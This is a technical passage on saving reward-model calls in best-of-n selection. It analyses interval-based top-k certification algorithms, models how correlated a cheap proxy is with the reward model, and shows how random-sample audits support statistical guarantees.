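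The size of the ambiguous set depends on the near-tie mass m(η), the number of items whose value lies within η of the k-th best value, $t^*$. Let e now be the half-width of the widest interval. The interval of each true top-k item has a lower end of at least $t^* - 2e$, so the band can't start below $t^* - 2e$. An ambiguous item's interval reaches the band and is at most 2e wide, so its value is at least $t^* - 4e$. By the same argument from above, its value is at most $t^* + 4e$. STC therefore makes at most m(4e) strong calls.

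This bound has 4e where the fixed-limit rule had 2e, because STC never updates its estimate of the cut-off, which may be 2e too low. The fixed-limit rule compares unscored completions with exact scores. In the running example with e = 0.5 and k = 10, the bound is 371 calls for STC and 92 for the fixed-limit rule.

### Adaptive methods

The other three algorithms in *Top-k on a Budget* use the result of each strong call. TA-Certify adapts the threshold rule to intervals. It ranks the items by their weak estimates and makes strong calls in that order. It stops when the k-th best exact value is at least as high as the upper end of every remaining interval.

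ACE takes the k items whose intervals have the highest upper ends as provisional winners. It then compares the provisional winner with the lowest lower end to the outsider with the highest upper end. If this winner's lower end is at least as high as the outsider's upper end, the provisional winners are the true top k and ACE stops. Otherwise, it makes a strong call on whichever of the two has the wider interval and repeats the process.

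Sui and Tang (2026) prove in *Certify the Decision, Not Every Score* that a stopping test of this kind is necessary and sufficient, as long as every combination of values within the intervals is possible, so a method that must never be wrong can't stop sooner with the same information. Such a method can save more calls only by making better choices about which items to score.

An example with six completions and k = 2 shows how much the choice of items matters.

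| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak estimate | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Interval | 0.85–0.95 | 0.65–0.75 | 0.58–0.62 | 0.53–0.57 | 0.24–0.74 | 0.15–0.25 |
| Exact score | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.22 |

TA-Certify scores A and B, and its second-best exact score is then 0.69. It can't stop, because E might score as high as 0.74. But E is fifth on the list, so the algorithm scores C and D first, even though neither could reach 0.69. It makes five calls in total. ACE starts with A and B as provisional winners. B could be as low as 0.65 and E as high as 0.74, so ACE scores E, which has the wider interval, and gets 0.45. The strongest outsider is now C, which can't exceed 0.62, and ACE stops after one call. (STC scores B and E.)

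Any correct method would have needed at least one call here. Gupta, Sabharwal and Sen (2011), in *The update complexity of selection and related problems*, define a "witness set" as a group of items such that every correct method must query at least one. B and E form a witness set because their intervals overlap at the cut-off, so we can't tell which belongs in the top two without scoring at least one of them.

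TA-Certify wasted calls in the example for two reasons. It scored the winners, A and B, although their places could be confirmed without exact scores. It also ranked candidates by estimate, so it had to score C and D before reaching E. Sorting by the upper ends of the intervals fixes the second problem. The order becomes A, B, E, and the search stops after three calls.

With the candidates sorted this way, the threshold rule makes at most k more calls than the minimum needed to prove the answer. When any correct method stops, the weakest winner's guaranteed score is at most $s_k$, so the method must have scored every loser whose upper end is above $s_k$. Ties aside, the threshold rule scores only those losers and the k winners. Similarly, Gupta and colleagues prove that their algorithm for finding the k-th smallest value exceeds the minimum number of queries by at most k or n − k, whichever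 is smaller.

In ordinary best-of-n, where k is 1, ACE can save at most one call over the threshold rule if the developer sorts completions by upper end. With a single error limit e for all completions, sorting by p is the same as sorting by upper end, so the plain rule from earlier in this section is already almost as good as possible. ACE is more useful when k is large, or when the developer would otherwise rank completions by estimates that vary widely in reliability.

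The paper's last algorithm, ACE-W, also chooses which items receive weak queries. It starts with a few for every item, then gives each further query to the ambiguous item with the widest interval. When the weak queries run out or no ambiguous items are left, it freezes the intervals and runs ACE. A developer who prefers to give every item the same number of weak queries, N, can keep doubling N until the ambiguous set is small enough for the strong calls available. Choosing N in advance is harder because it requires knowing how close together the values near the cut-off are.

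### Why ACE can make fewer calls than the lower bound

ACE makes at most m(4e) strong calls, the same limit as STC. *Top-k on a Budget* also proves that any method that is right with probability 1 − δ must make at least a number of strong calls proportional to m(e). In the running example with e = 0.5 and k = 10, m(e) is about 31 and m(4e) is about 371. Multiplying the distance by four multiplies the number of completions by about twelve because scores are much more common further from the upper tail.

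In the synthetic experiments, however, ACE's strong calls averaged only 2.56% of m(e), and ACE-W's averaged 1.31%. This is compatible with the theorem because its lower bound need only hold for some set of values consistent with the intervals. The proof constructs such a set by giving m items the same interval, centred on the cut-off, and placing k of their values slightly above the centre and the rest slightly below. The intervals don't show which items are above, so a method has to score nearly all m of them.

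In ordinary pools, items have different estimates, and many with values close to the cut-off have intervals that lie clearly on one side of it. The near-tie mass m(e) still counts these items because it compares each item's distance from the cut-off with the widest interval in the pool. One item with a very wide interval can therefore make m(e) very large, even if all the others are easy to settle. With about 316,000 items, m(e) was around 220,000, while ACE-W made 90.7 strong calls on average.

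A more informative yardstick is the hindsight minimum, the fewest evaluations that could have proved the answer to someone who already knew all the values. Sui and Tang calculate it for the task of finding, among 30 classifiers tested on 105 datasets, the three with the lowest average loss on their own worst tenth of the datasets. Of the 3,150 results, 554 would have been enough in hindsight. Their algorithm needed 630 when it used predictions based on past results to choose what to look up next, and 709 when it learned only from the results it had already looked up. Choosing at random among the results for the classifier under examination took about 1,900.

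Sui and Tang also show that no method is guaranteed to stay near this minimum. As with the 1,000 tied completions in the previous section, a single result may decide the outcome, with no way to tell in advance which one. When each completion has a single score and the developer sorts by upper end, this can't happen except with ties, because the excess is at most k. It could happen if a completion's score combined the verdicts of many judges.

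### The experiments

The synthetic tests in *Top-k on a Budget* used 10,000 items and k = 100. The values had a gap of 0.05 around the cut-off, with up to 200 near-ties close to it and the remaining items well below. Each item got 12 weak estimates, which had noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. All the methods found the exact top 100 every time.

The methods differed most in how their calls grew with the number of items. From 10,000 items to about 300,000, the ambiguous set grew from roughly 1,800 to 53,000. STC scores that whole set, so its calls stayed at about 18% of the items. ACE went from about 200 calls to 800, while ACE-W stayed at about 100. At 316,000 items, ACE-W made 90.7 calls, fewer than the 100 winners, so it must have accepted some winners without scoring them. A method that works down a list and scores every winner would need at least 100 calls.

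This growth is sublinear partly because the test data kept the number of serious contenders at a few hundred, and nearly all the added items were clearly bad. Generating more completions from a language model adds good ones as well as bad ones, which raises the cut-off and brings new contenders near it. The running example accounts for this by using a normal distribution, and its call counts still grow slowly, but only when the error limit is tight. The number of weak queries also grew in proportion to the number of items, from 120,000 to about 3.6 million.

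The other experiment used real data. The task was to find the 10 most valuable of 100 training documents for a classifier that tells posts about computer graphics from posts about medicine. A document's value was its Shapley value, its average contribution to the classifier's accuracy over different combinations of the other documents. The weak oracle estimated that value from 64 random trials and the strong oracle from 8,192.

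| Method | Strong calls, out of 100 | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| STC | 83.5 ± 19.1 | 10,907 |
| TA-Certify | 66.0 ± 26.5 | 8,768 |
| ACE | 33.3 ± 9.3 | 4,575 |
| ACE-W | 29.4 ± 11.4 | 3,932 |

TA-Certify, the direct descendant of the database algorithm, saved the least of the three adaptive methods, making about 33 more calls than ACE. Confirming the winners can explain at most 10 of these, since k was 10 and the threshold rule would have come within 10 calls of the minimum if it had sorted by upper end. The rest probably come from ranking by estimate, which leaves items with wide intervals far down the list, as with E in the example. If so, a developer could get much of ACE's advantage just by sorting the list by upper end instead.

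The pool was also small, and the intervals were wide. STC could rule only about 16 documents in or out without a strong call, even though each weak estimate averaged 64 trials.

### Do these assumptions fit reward models?

*Top-k on a Budget* has no experiments with language models, so whether its savings carry over depends on how well its assumptions fit best-of-n selection. The assumption about the strong oracle fits well because the top k is defined by the reward-model score. A call therefore gives a completion's exact value, as long as the model returns the same score each time.

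The assumption about the weak oracle usually fails. In the data-valuation test, the weak and strong oracles ran the same procedure for different numbers of trials, so more weak trials brought the estimate closer to the strong one. A small reward model is a different model from the large one, with its own errors, and it gives the same completion the same score every time, so repeated queries add no information. A developer who calculated an interval from the spread of those scores would find no spread, and each further query would shrink the interval around the same value. If that value was wrong, ACE-W could certify the wrong completions with high confidence.

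Some setups do match the paper's model. A developer might use a language model with some randomness in its answers as a judge, and define r as the average of 100 verdicts on a completion. A few verdicts then give an unbiased estimate of r, and more verdicts improve it. Stopping early saves verdicts rather than calls to a larger model.

Research on "multi-fidelity" problems is closer to the case of learned proxies. In *Optimal Multi-Fidelity Best-Arm Identification*, Poiani, Degenne and colleagues (2024) study a choice among options that can be tested at several levels of accuracy, where results from a cheaper level may be biased up to some limit. Repeating the cheap tests removes the noise but leaves the bias. In this section's terms, an interval's half-width can never fall below the bias limit, so the developer must again use a fixed e. Poiani and colleagues assume that the limit is known,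 and estimating it from data is a separate problem.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the proxy's own confidence can supply the intervals. In one test, a cheap judge made the selections, and a more expensive oracle rechecked the prompts on which the judge's margin was smallest. This worked about as well as rechecking prompts at random. The margin had a correlation of only 0.063 with whether the judge was right, and the judge's mistakes on high-margin prompts were often the more serious ones. The test was about which prompts to recheck, not which completions of one prompt to score. Still, intervals based on those margins would often be too narrow where the judge was wrong.

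Limits are safer when they come from a score made up of bounded parts. Sui and Tang needed no learned error limit, because every loss in their data lay between 0 and 1. They used predictions only to choose which result to look up next. When they shuffled the predictions, the number of evaluations rose to between 1.17 and 1.43 times the hindsight minimum, but the answer stayed correct. A developer whose reward is the average of ten yes-or-no checks could do the same. A completion that has passed two of its first seven checks can score at most 0.5, so the developer can drop it if k others are already certain to score higher.

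Wang and colleagues tested a proxy on real language-model completions without any guarantee. They trained a decision tree to predict reward-model scores from features such as length and formatting. Each prompt had 32 responses, and they called the reward model only on those the tree rated highly. On mathematics problems with Llama-3.1-8B, this took up to 19 times fewer calls than scoring every response, including the calls used to train the tree, and accuracy fell from 92.95% to 91.16%.

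The result may mostly show that a random response was already good enough, with the tree contributing little. When training responses score well on average, the method for mathematics and code skips the reward model on any prompt where the tree's predicted scores vary less than a threshold, and returns a random response. The researchers set this threshold at the 99th percentile of the training prompts, so the method would pick at random on roughly 99% of prompts. Training used 5% or 10% of the prompts, and scoring responses for 5% in training and almost none afterwards would cut reward-model calls by a factor of nearly 20. On open-ended instructions, where finding the best response matters more, Wang and colleagues report that the method saves little and loses quality.

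## How many reward-model calls does a proxy of given accuracy save?

Few proxies have a known hard limit on their errors, but a developer can measure how closely a proxy's scores correlate with the reward model's. If the two scores are jointly normal, that correlation determines how many calls the developer needs. A 95% chance of scoring the best of 1,000 completions takes about 14 calls at a correlation of 0.9 and about 422 at 0.5. The developer needs more calls to prove that the best completion is among those scored.

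### A model with one number

Standardise p and r to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 among the completions of one prompt, and write ρ for their correlation. If they are jointly normal, then

$$p = \rho\, r + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\varepsilon,$$

where ε is standard normal and independent of r. The same equation holds with p and r exchanged, so a completion with proxy score p has a reward-model score spread around ρp with standard deviation $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. This is 0.44 for ρ = 0.9 and 0.71 for ρ = 0.7. A proxy with a correlation of 0.7 sounds good, but knowing its score narrows the spread of r by only 29%.

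If the proxy and the reward model have correlation ρ, they put two random completions in the same order with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. This is 86% for ρ = 0.9, 75% for 0.7 and 67% for 0.5, compared with 50% for guessing.

Statisticians studied this kind of selection long before language models. If we sort items by one score, the other score of the item in a given position is its "concomitant". Pham (2020), in *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics*, uses the theory to search large collections of vectors and sets out two formulas from David and Galambos. Applied to the completion with the highest reward-model score, $r_{\max}$, they give the mean and variance of its proxy score:

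$$E[p_{\text{best}}] = \rho\, E[r_{\max}], \qquad \text{Var}[p_{\text{best}}] = 1-\rho^2 + \rho^2\, \text{Var}[r_{\max}].$$

For the running example's 1,000 completions, $r_{\max}$ again has a mean of 3.24, and its standard deviation is 0.35 by the formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. With ρ = 0.7, the best completion therefore has an average proxy score of 2.27. This is well above most of the pool, but several other completions will usually rank higher.

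### How the number of calls grows

A rough calculation shows how far down the proxy list the best completion tends to be.

1. The share of a standard normal distribution above x is roughly $e^{-x^2/2}$, ignoring a factor that changes slowly. The best of n completions lies where we expect about one completion, so $n e^{-x^2/2} = 1$ and its reward-model score is about $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$.
2. Its proxy score is, on average, ρ times that, or $\rho\sqrt{2\ln n}$.
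3. The number of completions with a higher proxy score is about

$$n\, e^{-\rho^2 \ln n} = n^{1-\rho^2}.$$

Any positive correlation makes the exponent less than 1, so the growth is sublinear. But the exponent depends on the square of ρ, so a weak proxy barely lowers it. With ρ = 0.9, the exponent is 0.19, and generating ten times as many completions moves the best one only about 1.5 times as far down the list. With ρ = 0.3, the exponent is 0.91, and the best one moves about eight times as far down.

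The formula predicts how the best completion's rank grows with $n$ better than it predicts the rank itself. For 1,000 completions, $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ is 3.72, well above the true mean maximum of 3.24. With exact normal probabilities and ρ = 0.7, the best completion typically ranks about 12th of 1,000, 35th of 10,000 and 105th of 100,000. Each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies the rank by about three, close to the predicted factor of 3.2.

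The best completion's position varies a lot around these typical values. For 1,000 completions and ρ = 0.7, the mean position is about 35, because the proxy sometimes ranks the best completion very low. *Distribution and Expected Value of the Rank of a Concomitant* (David, O'Connell and Yang, 1977) derives the distribution of this position and tabulates it for the normal case. It also finds that large-sample formulas need fairly small corrections even for modest n.

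### Finding the best completion

A developer who wants a 95% chance of scoring the best completion has to allow for an unlucky proxy score. In 5% of cases, a normal error is more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean. If we fix the best reward-model score at 3.24, its proxy score is then above $3.24\rho - 1.645\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ with 95% probability, and the developer has to score every completion above that level:

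$$\text{calls} \approx n\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(3.24\,\rho - 1.645\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\right)\right].$$

For ρ = 0.7, the level is 1.09, which about 13.7% of completions exceed, so the reward model is called 137 times. It is called 14 times for ρ = 0.9 and 422 times for ρ = 0.5. Letting the best score vary from pool to pool raises the number of calls to roughly 19 for ρ = 0.9, 150 for ρ = 0.7 and 430 for ρ = 0.5.

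The developer scores a smaller share of the completions in larger pools. With ρ = 0.7, the share falls from 14% of 1,000 completions to 6.4% of 10,000 and 2.9% of 100,000. With ρ = 0.5, it falls from 42% to 31% and 22%. Both shares fall more slowly than the exponent implies, because the allowance for bad luck covers more completions as the pool grows.

Rogers, in *Selection using a dichotomized auxiliary variate* (1985), posed the same problem for any objects whose quality is hard to measure but related to something easier to measure. Rogers selected every object whose easy measurement exceeded a fixed level. Yeo and David, in *Selection through an associated characteristic* (1984), selected a fixed number of objects with the highest easy measurements and calculated the probability that these included the k best.

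### Proving that it is the best

A developer who has scored 137 completions probably has the best one but can't tell from that count alone. A proof can use a separate limit for each completion, as in *Top-k on a Budget*, with the same 0.005% chance of failure for each and 5% in total. Only scores above the limit matter here, so each limit has to be 3.89 standard deviations above the predicted score:

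$$\rho\, p + 3.89\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

Suppose the developer has found a completion with a score of 3.24. The search can stop when the next limit on the list falls below 3.24, which happens at a proxy score of $(3.24 - 3.89\sqrt{1-\rho^2})/\rho$. For ρ = 0.7, this proxy score is 0.66, and about 255 completions have higher proxy scores. The number is 43 for ρ = 0.9 and 602 for ρ = 0.5.

Proving takes so many more calls because it has to allow for a much larger error. Whether the developer finds the best completion depends on one error, the proxy's error on that completion. A proof has to cover every unscored completion, any of which might be the one the proxy underrated most. The required allowance, 3.89 standard deviations here, also increases with n, at about the same rate as the best score. Repeating the earlier calculation with this allowance gives a different exponent:

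$$\text{calls to prove} \approx n^{\,1-\left(\frac{1-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}{\rho}\right)^2}.$$

| ρ | Exponent for finding | Exponent for proving with separate limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The number of calls needed to find the best completion and the number needed to prove it is the best both grow sublinearly with n, but the gap between them widens. For 100,000 completions and ρ = 0.7, finding the best with 95% probability takes about 2,900 calls, and proving it takes about 9,900.

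### A less wasteful stopping rule

Separate limits leave most of the permitted chance of error unused. When the search stops after 255 calls, the next completion on the list has a 0.005% chance of beating 3.24, and those further down have far smaller chances. These chances add up to about 0.4%, while the developer was willing to accept 5%.

A better rule adds up the actual chances. After each call:

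1. Let s be the highest reward-model score so far.
2. For each unscored completion, calculate the chance that it would beat s:

$$q_i = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{s - \rho\, p_i}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right).$$

3. Stop if the sum of these chances is at most 5%.

The probability that at least one unscored completion beats s can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities $q_i$. The developer can check this sum after every call without weakening the guarantee, because each $q_i$ takes into account everything learned so far. The check takes almost no computation, since the developer has all the proxy scores from the start.

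This table compares the methods for 1,000 completions. The last two columns assume that the developer has already found a completion scoring 3.24.

| ρ | Typical position of the best | Calls to include the best, 95% | Calls to prove it, separate limits | Calls to prove it, summed chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 14 | 43 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 137 | 255 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 53 | 422 | 602 | 293 |

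The summed rule can prove the answer in fewer calls than the 137 needed to include the best completion with 95% probability, because those 137 calls are fixed in advance and have to cover pools in which the proxy ranks the best completion badly. When the summed rule stops depends on the scores found so far. With ρ = 0.7, it can stop after about 10 calls if the best score is 3.6, which is unusually high for 1,000 completions. If the best score is only 2.9, the search continues to about 210 calls.

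Summing the probabilities also brings the exponent back to $1-\rho^2$. However large the pool, we expect only about one completion to score above the typical best, so the sum depends on where the proxy would rank one such completion. The allowance for error therefore needn't grow with n.

The saving depends on the normal distribution being accurate several standard deviations from its centre, where data are scarce, whereas the proof for the fixed error limit e didn't depend on the distribution's shape. But even if the rule misses the winner 10% of the time instead of 5%, the loss would be small. With ρ = 0.7, a missed winner would typically beat the chosen completion by only about 0.2 standard deviations.

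### The same gap in experiments with linear models

The threshold algorithm also tends to find the answer long before it can prove that the answer is correct. Stock, Dembczyński and colleagues (2016), in *Exact and efficient top-K inference for multi-target prediction*, tested it on models that choose among very many possible labels and score each one with a weighted sum of features. Each feature supplies one of the algorithm's sorted lists.

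In one of their small examples, with ten items and four features, the algorithm finds the best item in the first round, after scoring three items, but has to score two more before it can stop. In larger tests, they followed 100 searches for the top five items on a music-recommendation dataset and on a protein-function dataset. The algorithm often had the correct five long before it stopped. In most searches, the fifth-best score so far rose little after a few hundred rounds.

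The threshold explains the delay. It adds up the best remaining value in every list, as if one unseen label could have all of them. With many features, such a label is very unlikely to exist, but the algorithm still has to rule it out. The number of labels scored therefore rose steeply with the number of features when Stock and colleagues assigned Wikipedia articles to 325,056 categories:

| Features | Average number of categories scored | Top choice correct |
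|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 | 18.2% |
| 100 | 442 | 19.7% |
| 1,000 | 8,996 | 23.7% |

Even the last figure is only 2.8% of the categories, and the answer is always the model's top choice. If a good answer is enough, Stock and colleagues suggest stopping early, a variant called the halted threshold algorithm.

These results use scores with no random error, so they don't test the normal model. But they show that most of a long search can go to proving that an item already found is the best. In best-of-n selection, a developer who stops early, without that proof, would often already have the completion the reward model scores highest.

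### Compared with scoring a random subset

The baseline from the running example, scoring 100 random completions, has an expected best score of 2.51. Using the same 100 calls on the completions with the highest proxy scores gives much better results:

| Which 100 completions | Chance of including the best | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 2.51 |
| Top 100 by proxy, ρ = 0.3 | 37% | about 2.9 |
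| Top 100 by proxy, ρ = 0.5 | 65% | about 3.1 |
| Top 100 by proxy, ρ = 0.7 | 90% | about 3.2 |
| Top 100 by proxy, ρ = 0.9 | over 99% | 3.24 |

A developer choosing completions at random would have to make roughly 900 calls to match the proxy with ρ = 0.7. Even with a weak proxy (ρ = 0.3), the top 100 completions recover more than half of the score that random choice loses, although they probably don't include the best completion. A developer who just wants a high score may therefore still find a proxy worth using when it is too weak to prove anything.

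*Distribution of the Maximum of Concomitants of Selected Order Statistics* (Nagaraja and David, 1994) studies the quantity in the last column, the highest true score among items selected by another score. This maximum rises quickly at first. With ρ = 0.7, the proxy's top choice has an expected reward-model score of 2.27 before any calls. Scoring the top ten raises the expected maximum to about 3.0, and the next 90 calls add only about 0.2.

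The first few calls therefore help far more than the rest. If ρ is above about 0.77, using the proxy alone would give a better result than the 100 random calls, since 0.77 × 3.24 is about 2.5.

### Where real proxies fall on the scale

Few researchers report the correlation between a proxy and a reward model among completions of one prompt. The best evidence is indirect. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied how much reward models disagree. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, varying only the random seeds within each size. They then selected the best of n responses with one reward model and scored it with the others.

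The formula from David and Galambos turns their results into a correlation. If two models' scores have the same spread, selecting with one raises the other's average score by ρ times as much. For the medium-sized models on a summarisation task, choosing the best of 64 raised the selecting model's average score from 0.785 to 2.907. It raised the average score from models with different pretraining seeds to 2.348. The ratio of these gains is

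$$\rho \approx \frac{2.348 - 0.785}{2.907 - 0.785} \approx 0.74.$$

Across three sizes and two tasks, the ratio at the largest n is between 0.74 and 0.81 for models with different pretraining seeds, and between 0.89 and 0.94 for models that share their pretraining. In a pool of 1,000 completions, including the best one with 95% probability would take about 50 to 100 calls with different seeds and 6 to 16 with shared pretraining.

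The normal model fits these data reasonably well. Pairs of models with different pretraining put two responses in the same order 78% to 81% of the time, which corresponds to correlations of 0.77 to 0.83. If the models agreed less about very good responses than about ordinary ones, the ratio should fall as n grows. It falls only slightly for the medium-sized summarisation models, from 0.76 at n = 2 to 0.74 at n = 64. But results from a pool of 64 are weak evidence of how well models agree about the best responses in a pool of 1,000.

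These figures are probably closer to the upper end of the range than to what a typical proxy would achieve. The models had the same training data and were the same size, so using one to rank completions for another would save no computation. A smaller model has less capacity to reproduce the larger one's judgements. But a developer can train a proxy to imitate the reward model, which Eisenstein and colleagues didn't try.

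*HSRM* (2026) presents a reward model that, like SWIFT, reads the generator's hidden states, and compares it with simple scores such as confidence and length. The model beat the best simple score in 12 of 16 combinations of dataset and generator and tied in two, even though the best simple score was chosen separately for each combination. The best simple score varied across combinations, so a correlation measured for length or confidence on one task may not hold on another. Like the SWIFT results, these results measure accuracy, not correlation with a larger reward model.

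Two papers report correlations for a related question, how well the reward model's score for an unfinished response predicts its score for the finished one. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025), the correlation over 50 prompts rose from 0.51 after one block of text to 0.97 after three. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) gives about 0.78 after 32 tokens and more than 0.90 after 64. Scoring unfinished text still takes a reward-model call, so these scores can't serve as a proxy that saves calls. But the correlations suggest that the beginning of a response contains much of the information that a scorer that uses less compute would need.

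### Measuring the correlation

A correlation pooled over many prompts can greatly overstate the correlation within each prompt. Suppose p and r have a correlation of 0.5 within each prompt, and both are higher on easy prompts. If the differences between prompts are the same for both scores and as large as the differences within a prompt, the pooled correlation is 0.75. A developer relying on that figure would expect to need about 90 calls for 1,000 completions but would actually need 422.

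In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) subtracted a separate baseline for each prompt from six reward models' scores for responses to many prompts. This left the order within every prompt unchanged but replaced between 23% and 50% of the responses in the top 30% of the combined pool. Best-of-n selection compares only responses to the same prompt, so the developer should calculate the correlation separately for each prompt.

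The correlation may also differ from prompt to prompt. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024), which measured the correlation between unfinished and finished responses within single prompts, gives this as a reason to vary how aggressively the method discards responses. But estimating ρ for each prompt isn't easy. If the true value is 0.7, scoring 100 random completions of a prompt, which takes 100 reward-model calls, gives an estimate that is usually within 0.1 of it. That still leaves a fivefold uncertainty in the number of calls needed to include the best of 1,000, which ranges from 54 for ρ = 0.8 to 265 for ρ = 0.6.

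### More than one winner

Including all of the top k takes many more calls than including the best, for two reasons. The tenth-best completion has a lower reward-model score than the best, so the proxy ranks it lower on average. The developer also has ten chances to miss one. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the integral for the expected score at any position, which is about 2.34 for the tenth best of 1,000. By the same approximation as before, including the whole top ten with 95% probability takes roughly these numbers of calls:

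| ρ | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14 | 125 |
| 0.7 | 137 | 510 |
| 0.5 | 422 | 820 |

For a fixed k, the exponent is still $1-\rho^2$, because all k scores stay close to $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ as the pool grows. This changes if the developer keeps a fixed share of the pool, such as the top 1%. Rogers shows that the chance that all the winners score above a fixed proxy level then falls to zero as n grows, because more and more winners are near the cut-off and the proxy is bound to underrate some of them.

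The developer may not need exactly the best ten, for example when choosing completions for further training. The best ten of 1,000 have an average score of about 2.6. With ρ = 0.7, the best ten of the proxy's top 100 average less than 0.1 below that, while the best ten of 100 random completions average about 1.7.

### When the scores aren't normal

The exponent depends on how quickly the upper tail of the reward-model scores thins out compared with the proxy's errors. Suppose the proxy score p equals the reward-model score r plus a normal error of fixed variance. If r has an exponential tail, which thins out more slowly than a normal one, the number of completions within a given distance of the best stays about the same as n grows, so the number of calls levels off. If r is instead uniformly distributed, a fixed share of the pool lies within any given distance of the best, so the number of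 calls is proportional to n even though p and r are positively correlated.

The relationship between the two scores in the tail also matters. *Concomitants of extremes* (1998) examines the probability that the same item ranks first on both scores. As the sample grows, this probability falls to zero for jointly normal scores with ρ below 1. With stronger dependence in the tail, it can settle at a positive value, and the proxy's first choice then remains the true best in a fixed share of pools. The summarisation models of Eisenstein and colleagues look more like the normal case. Models with different pretraining chose the same response from 64 in 26% to 30% of cases, close to what joint normality would predict for their correlations.

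A proxy can also correlate well with r over the whole pool but poorly among the best completions, and then all these call counts are too low. A developer can check for this by scoring some completions far down the proxy list and seeing whether high scores are more common there than the model predicts.

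## What can be promised without a known error bound?

Even if the proxy's errors are unbounded, a developer can promise something weaker than finding the exact top k. Scoring 299 random completions with the reward model gives a 95% chance of finding one in the top 1%, regardless of n or the quality of the proxy. Promising to find most of the top k, for a fixed k, is much harder and can take a number of reward-model calls proportional to n. A developer who needs only one acceptable completion can keep total computation within a constant factor of the minimum if a higher proxy score never lowers the chance that a completion is acceptable.

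### A good completion, or one in the top 1%

The simplest promise is that the returned completion's reward-model score will reach a fixed level. The developer can check this from that completion's score alone, so the unscored ones don't matter. In the running example, 2.3% of completions score above 2. Scoring in random order finds one after 44 calls on average, and within 131 calls with 95% probability. If the scores are jointly normal and ρ = 0.7, the completion the proxy ranks first scores above 2 about 64% of the time. The proxy affects only the speed of the search, and the promise requires only that enough completions reach the level. The level is hard to choose because raw scores aren't comparable across prompts.

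A promise about rank avoids this problem. If a developer scores m random completions, the chance that all of them miss the top 1% is $0.99^m$, which falls below 5% at m = 299. The top 0.1% takes 2,995 calls. These numbers don't grow with n. (A pool of 1,000 needs slightly fewer calls for the top 1%, 258, because the sample uses up a good part of the pool.)

However, this promise allows the selected completion to score well below the best in a large pool. The best of 299 random completions has an expected score of about 2.9, whether they come from a pool of 1,000 or 100,000, while the best of all 100,000 has an expected score of about 4.4. With random scoring alone, a developer has no reason to generate more than 299 completions. A larger pool helps only if the proxy chooses which completions to score. The developer can combine the two methods by scoring 299 completions at random and then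 working down the proxy list. The promise still holds because the extra calls can't lower the best score.

### Auditing the unscored completions

Random scoring can also test how many good completions a proxy ranking has missed. Suppose a developer has 10,000 completions, scores the 1,000 that the proxy ranks highest with the reward model, and keeps the best ten, making the tenth-best score the cut-off. The developer then scores 300 of the remaining 9,000, chosen at random, and none beats the cut-off. If 1% or more of the 9,000 did beat it, the probability of finding none in the sample would be at most $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that less than 1% of the 9,000 beat the cut-off.

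One per cent of 9,000 is 90 completions, more than enough to replace the whole top ten. To rule out even a single better completion with 95% confidence, the developer would have to score 95% of the 9,000, or 8,550.

The audit supports a promise about quantiles. With fewer than 90 better completions left unscored, all ten that the developer kept are in the top 1% of the pool. Random scoring would need roughly 1,500 calls for the same promise, so using 1,300 saves little. With ρ = 0.9, though, scoring the proxy's top 50 first would usually be enough and would bring the total under 400 calls.

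An error limit e estimated from a random sample may be too low for the best completion, because the best completions are disproportionately ones that the proxy underrates. With 95% confidence, the largest value of r − p among 300 random completions exceeds at least 99% of the values in the pool. But with ρ = 0.7 and jointly normal scores, a limit that covers 99% of all completions fails to cover the best of 1,000 about 12% of the time. An exact search that used this limit could therefore miss the best completion far more than 1% of the time.

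Repeated audits need a stricter test. If a developer finds a better completion in an audit, they may go further down the proxy list and audit again. Each audit has up to a 5% chance of passing when it shouldn't, and over ten audits the chance of at least one false pass can reach 40%. Allowing each of the ten audits only a 0.5% chance keeps the total within 5%, but raises each sample from 299 completions to 528.

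A similar problem arises if the developer keeps extending one audit and checking the result. Marchant, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues (2026), in *ACTIS*, describe a test by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas that allows this. It works like a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the next random completion will fall below the cut-off. Let Z be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Each draw multiplies the capital by

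$$1 + \lambda\,(Z - 0.99),$$

where λ sets the size of the bet. If the true share below the cut-off is 99% or less, the capital's expected value never grows, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore look after every call and stop once the capital reaches 20. Betting everything gets there after 299 clean draws, as in the simple audit, but one better completion wipes out the capital. Betting half takes 595 clean draws, and each better completion adds about 138 more.

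### Most of the top k

Database researchers have studied promises about recall, which is the share of the wanted items that a search returns, and precision, which is the share of the returned items that are wanted. Kang, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies*, present a method called SUPG. One of their examples is a biology lab with about nine months of video of flowering bushes, of which under 0.1% of frames showed hummingbirds. A person could label any frame correctly, but only an image classifier could get through all of them. SUPG works as follows:

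1. Compute the proxy score of every item.
2. Choose a sample and run the expensive check on it.
3. Use the sample to set a cut-off on the proxy score, with a safety margin for sampling error.
4. Return every item above the cut-off, plus the wanted items in the sample.

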